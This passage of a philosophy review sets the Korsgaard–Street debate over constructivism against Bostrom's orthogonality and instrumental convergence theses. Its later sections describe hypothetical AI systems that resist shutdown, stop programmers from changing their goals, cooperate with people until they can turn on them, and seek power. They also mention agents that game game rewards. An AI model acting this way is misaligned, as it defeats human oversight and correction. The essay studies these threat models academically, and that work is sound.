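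They themselves identify the difficulty in discussing attempts to derive morality from agency. A conception of agency may be rich enough to have moral consequences, or thin enough to apply to everyone with a practical standpoint, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Their account of reasoning faces the same difficulty. They offer it as a sketch and concede that Kantian constructivists may need an account this radical.

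Samuel (2022), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, introduces other people even earlier in the argument, as a condition of being an agent at all. He starts from Korsgaard's complaint that arguments like Gewirth's, even if they worked, would show only that I have duties concerning you, not that I owe you anything. Samuel suspects that her own theory has the same fault. If I promise myself to smile at strangers and then don't, I have let myself down but have not wronged the strangers.

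He therefore turns to the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel, who held that agents need recognition from other agents. In Samuel's sense, to recognise someone is to treat her as able to judge what matters, and so to take her judgements seriously. The recognition also has to be shared. Two friends who each spot the other's reflection in a window, without realising that the other has seen them, have not recognised each other in this way. Korsgaard assumes that a person can step back from her impulses by herself, but Samuel thinks a person can do so only because others with whom she shares this recognition have challenged her judgements.

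This challenges the assumption, shared by Street and Korsgaard, that we can describe the practical standpoint by considering one agent at a time. But Samuel does not think particular duties follow. Mutual recognition may develop into many forms of social life, just as the capacity for language may develop into English or Mandarin, and only these forms settle what people owe one another. A witness in court, for example, has duties because a judge and lawyers treat her as a witness. Samuel thinks even the idea that everyone is a person, with the standing this brings, is a historical achievement and not a consequence of agency. He classes Street's theory with his own because neither tries to deduce morality from agency.

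Caligula could accept all this too. He may have needed other people to become an agent, and may still need some of them to treat him as one. But an emperor and his senators can recognize one another as agents while he treats slaves as property. If social life determines what people owe one another, a cruel enough society might permit what he does. Samuel admits that people who find their society oppressive will be uncomfortable with the apparent conservatism of his view.

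Kenneth Walden, Markovits's co-author, has also looked for something between practical reason as such and an agent's particular values. In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden (2018) compares it to grammar. The grammar of English lies between what a speaker wants to say and what all languages must have in common, and the speaker did not choose it and cannot change it at will. Similarly, people absorb social codes that determine which options they take seriously. Having a human body also shapes how they think about what to do.

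Walden's main example is Igor, who grew up with a code of honour and has just been insulted by a rival. Igor seems to have a reason to challenge him to a duel. But Street's instrumental principle covers only necessary means, and a duel is not necessary. Igor could save his honour by humiliating his rival in some cleverer way, or by persuading everyone that duelling is barbaric. Walden argues that Igor has a reason to fight because the code he has absorbed keeps those alternatives from being real options for him. If he is right, Street was wrong to think that the content of a person's reasons comes only from their own values. She could try to get the same result by attributing many more values to Igor, covering every alternative to a duel, but Walden thinks the code explains his behaviour better.

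A moral upbringing can work like the code of honour. Someone who has absorbed a rule against petty theft may never consider pocketing a stranger's wallet, and Walden holds that she then has no reason to take it, whatever else she values. He does not claim that everyone has such an upbringing or that its effects are permanent, since moral codes differ between communities and professional burglars can train themselves out of theirs. He accepts that to Kantians and Humeans his view may look like "a modest expansion of the Humean program." His view gives Caligula a reason to spare his victims only if he has absorbed a code that rules out torture, and a code like Igor's could give him one more reason to kill.

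## What the dispute means for the orthogonality thesis

Street expects few people to be like Caligula, because a shared history has given most humans some concern for others. An artificial agent would not have that history. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that even an alien, having evolved, would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an AI need not care about any of these. An AI's only basic goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island, calculate the digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible.

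Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows a few exceptions. For example, an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong therefore defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complicated and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

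### The Kantian objection

If Korsgaard is right that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to morality, a Kantian might argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could not care only about paperclips.

1. A superintelligence would be a rational agent.
2. Rational agency commits an agent to morality.
3. A fully rational agent acts on its commitments.
4. So a superintelligence would act morally.

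Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defends a conclusion of this kind, citing Korsgaard and Gewirth but not Street. He counts behaviour as action only if the agent's reasons, as well as physical causes, can explain it. A household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed is acting if it can explain that its joints are rusting and its mechanic has told it to avoid water. The reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent, and Hooker thinks immoral reasons are not. He argues that someone who lies because it is convenient adopts a policy that everyone lie when it is convenient. If everyone followed that policy, nobody would believe the lies. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons contradict themselves, so the lie is not an action, and that a truly autonomous machine must therefore be ethical.

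A paperclip maximizer could pass this test, because there would be more paperclips if every agent that wanted them turned whatever it could into paperclips. Hooker also argues that anyone who violates another agent's autonomy endorses the violation of his own by someone with the same reasons. A burglar who wants to keep his own belongings would not want to endorse that, but the maximizer would agree to be melted down if that produced more paperclips than keeping it running.

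Hooker's definition of action also gives people little protection. He imagines a robot that wrecks the furniture whenever its owner goes away. On his account the robot is not acting when it does this, but it still damages the furniture. The robot resembles Enoch's shmagent, which doesn't mind failing to qualify as an agent. Hooker accepts that some machines would be "clever scoundrels" and that people would need safeguards against them.

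### The paperclip maximizer as another Caligula

Street denies the second premise. The paperclip maximizer has the same structure as the ideally coherent Caligula, with paperclips in place of suffering. If it counts as valuing paperclips at all, then on Street's theory it has conclusive reason to turn people into paperclips.

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) explicitly connects the dispute to the orthogonality thesis. He says that if Korsgaard is right and only a coherent agent can be intelligent, every superintelligence will be ethical, but he then cites Gibbard's Caligula as a reason for doubt. He also names Street, but for her 2009 paper on a different example. Bostrom discusses Hume and Parfit but neither Korsgaard nor Street.

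Street, in her 2009 paper, and Bostrom both use Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom does not take a position on whether it is, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. According to Petersen, Street describes a being whose psychology changes every week so that pain does not trouble it on Tuesdays, and she argues that its indifference would be perfectly coherent. Bostrom's thesis requires only that such agents could plan well, so he does not need Street's claim that they would be making no mistake.

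Some recent writers on AI still look for values that agents might share simply because they are agents. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI system that responds to reasons will treat rules as external constraints if its developers impose them by threatening to modify it. The paper draws on Harry Frankfurt's idea of identifying wholeheartedly with one's values, and suggests that humans and digital agents could have a lot in common as agents. The paper requires such agents to initiate their own actions, respond to reasons and have a stable personality, but Caligula also meets these requirements.

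*Artificial Persons* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that even an AI without feelings could be committed to Rawls's principles of justice firmly enough to follow them when they became inconvenient. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since Bostrom also thinks people could build a superintelligence that valued moral goodness, and denies only that intelligence would guarantee such values.

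### If Korsgaard is right

Bostrom anticipates the objection that if there are objective moral facts, any fully rational agent would understand them and therefore be motivated to act on them. He replies that an agent could still be excellent at means-ends reasoning while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. He has moral realism in mind, but the reply works just as well against Korsgaard. A superintelligence is by definition good at planning, but the Kantian needs it to be rational in a more demanding sense.

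Korsgaard's argument starts with an agent who steps back from an impulse and asks whether to act on it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) calls this kind of capacity reflective agency, the ability to endorse one's own beliefs, desires and intentions rather than merely have them. A system might plan very well without it. *What might superintelligences value?*, an Oxford University Press blog post that contrasts Hume with Kant, gives the example of a "myopic machine" that manipulates its environment very efficiently but has no rational sophistication. Korsgaard's argument would not apply to this machine, or to an animal that simply goes after what it wants.

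It may also be hard to tell which systems her argument applies to. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* cites her view that an agent's actions must come from its normative commitments, but argues that identifying the internal mental states of AI systems is prohibitively difficult. Manna and Nath argue in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Kantian machines are not feasible. If they are right, the objection's first premise is false.

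Even a reflective superintelligence might act against its commitments. On Korsgaard's view, all human beings are committed to morality, yet they often behave badly. The third premise rules out acting against one's commitments only for fully rational agents, and being good at planning does not make an agent fully rational.

A Kantian could still say that a machine that does not value humanity does not really value paperclips either. But the orthogonality thesis concerns goals, and Armstrong requires much less for having a goal than a Kantian requires for valuing something. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever circumstances it starts in, he counts ice cream among its goals. Korsgaard might deny that the system values ice cream, but it would go on making it. According to Armstrong, anyone who rejects the thesis must also believe that, for some goal, a human society with a million years,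 huge resources and every incentive would still fail to build an efficient system that pursued it. Korsgaard's argument, even if sound, does not come close to showing that.

### If Street is right

Street's claim is about what reasons an agent has, and Bostrom's is about what goals a system can have. Even if she is right that Caligula has no reason to change, something else could prevent anyone from building a superintelligence like him.

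Perhaps any superintelligence would reconsider its goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examine an argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In their view, the second premise is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, but the first requires general intelligence like that of human beings, who can also ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. An adult playing chess with a young child, for instance, may decide that it would be better to let the child win.

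Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. On the usual picture, this system could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They see no good reason why it could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They cite Kant but not Korsgaard or Street, and they do not rely on what they call the "(presumed) Kantian thesis" that more intelligent beings would automatically be more ethical.

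Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the system might be able to have this thought and not care. It might write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only final goal is to win at Go, it will usually have no instrumental reason to adopt a different one, because then it would win less. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares the system to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his current goal. As one exception, Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would be willing to deal with it.

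Dung's answer assumes that only what serves the system's existing goals can motivate it. Korsgaard would reject this for reflective agents. Street's theory, which Dung does not discuss, offers the assumption some support, because she thinks people can assess a value only in light of their other values. A system with a single final goal, like her organism that values only its own survival, would have no other value against which to assess that goal.

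But Street's theory also shows where Dung's answer may not apply. Müller and Cannon say that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and revise it. That is plausible, because such a person would presumably also care about friends, comfort or not being bored. An AI system with many goals might likewise find that some of them conflict and give some up. The result would depend on its initial goals, so it might become kinder or only more consistent.

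Dung recognises that people change their final goals. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers make this doubtful. His better reply is that developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and that they can reward almost anything. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

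*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more sceptical. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for separating intelligence completely from values. In evolved organisms, the two developed together, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This objection does not depend on Kant, and it would stand even if Street were completely right. But its evidence is stronger for animals than for machines that people train for other purposes. The values it describes are also not especially moral, since a predator uses its intelligence for its own benefit.

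Moral realists can also object to the orthogonality thesis. They can agree with Street that valuing has no moral content and still hold that there are moral facts. Street needs her separate argument against realism to rule those facts out. In Olle Häggström's version of the objection, which Dung discusses, a superintelligence would know the moral facts if there are any and we can know them. If, in addition, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it, the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

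Dung answers that the last claim, known as internalism, is about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose that a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. According to internalism, it was not sincerely making a moral judgement, but that doesn't stop it from killing everyone. Street's dilemma for Korsgaard relies on a similar point about what counts as an agent.

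Petersen's own argument avoids both realism and Korsgaard's claim about agency. He thinks most goals are too vague for programmers to specify in advance. Even a paperclip maximizer would have to work out whether to count staples, or paperclips too small to hold paper. It would have to learn its final goal by making its beliefs and goals fit together. It would also want its future selves to share that goal. But software can be copied, so there may be no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that descend from it. Petersen extends this reasoning back to the people who designed it, and then to everyone whose goals influenced theirs. He thinks a system that tried to make all these goals cohere would be reasoning ethically.

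Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from an AI's successors back to its designers. A paperclip maximizer that passes its goal on to its successors gets more paperclips, but it gains nothing comparable by serving its designers' wishes. It could learn exactly why they wanted paperclips and remain indifferent. Petersen gives only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, and he accepts that his argument may not cover systems with simple goals.

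None of this settles how likely a dangerous superintelligence is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who argue only that an intelligent system could have bad goals and then write as if they had shown that this is likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known case of an AI system carrying the wrong goal into a new situation comes close to the failures that catastrophe would require. That could be true even if the orthogonality thesis is correct.

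### Means that every agent needs

Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

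Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals resembles de Maagt's categorical instrumental reasons and Gewirth's list of what agents need in order to act. This comparison is an inference that neither Bostrom nor de Maagt makes. Armstrong comes close to it when he likens convergent goals to Rawls's primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever else they want.

Bostrom's version is more cautious than de Maagt's. He says these goals are useful to many agents in many situations, so an organism that wants only to die is not a counterexample. He also notes a program might not mind being deleted if a copy with the same goals carried on. For such agents, preserving their goals may matter more than preserving themselves.

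Unless a further argument extends it to other people, de Maagt's reply to Street gives a paperclip maximizer reasons to protect itself but none to be moral. To make paperclips, it needs to keep running, stop its programmers from changing its goal and obtain materials. Bostrom points out that human beings might threaten such a system and are made of matter it could use. It might cooperate with people for as long as this helped, then turn on them once it expected to do better without them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the orthogonality thesis matters here because, if most possible final goals give an agent reason to seek power, developers cannot count on its intelligence alone to make it averse to power.

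Gewirth's argument was meant to supply the missing step. Armstrong reports that A. Kornai has used the argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. But the maximizer can refuse that step, as Caligula does. It can resist being switched off without claiming that anyone ought to leave it on.

If the Kantian argument succeeded, people and autonomous machines would have moral duties to each other. Hooker thinks it would be wrong for the owner of an autonomous household robot to throw it away just because he wanted a newer one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that AIs that followed Kant would have to avoid lying to people or killing them, but might not care whether people flourished.
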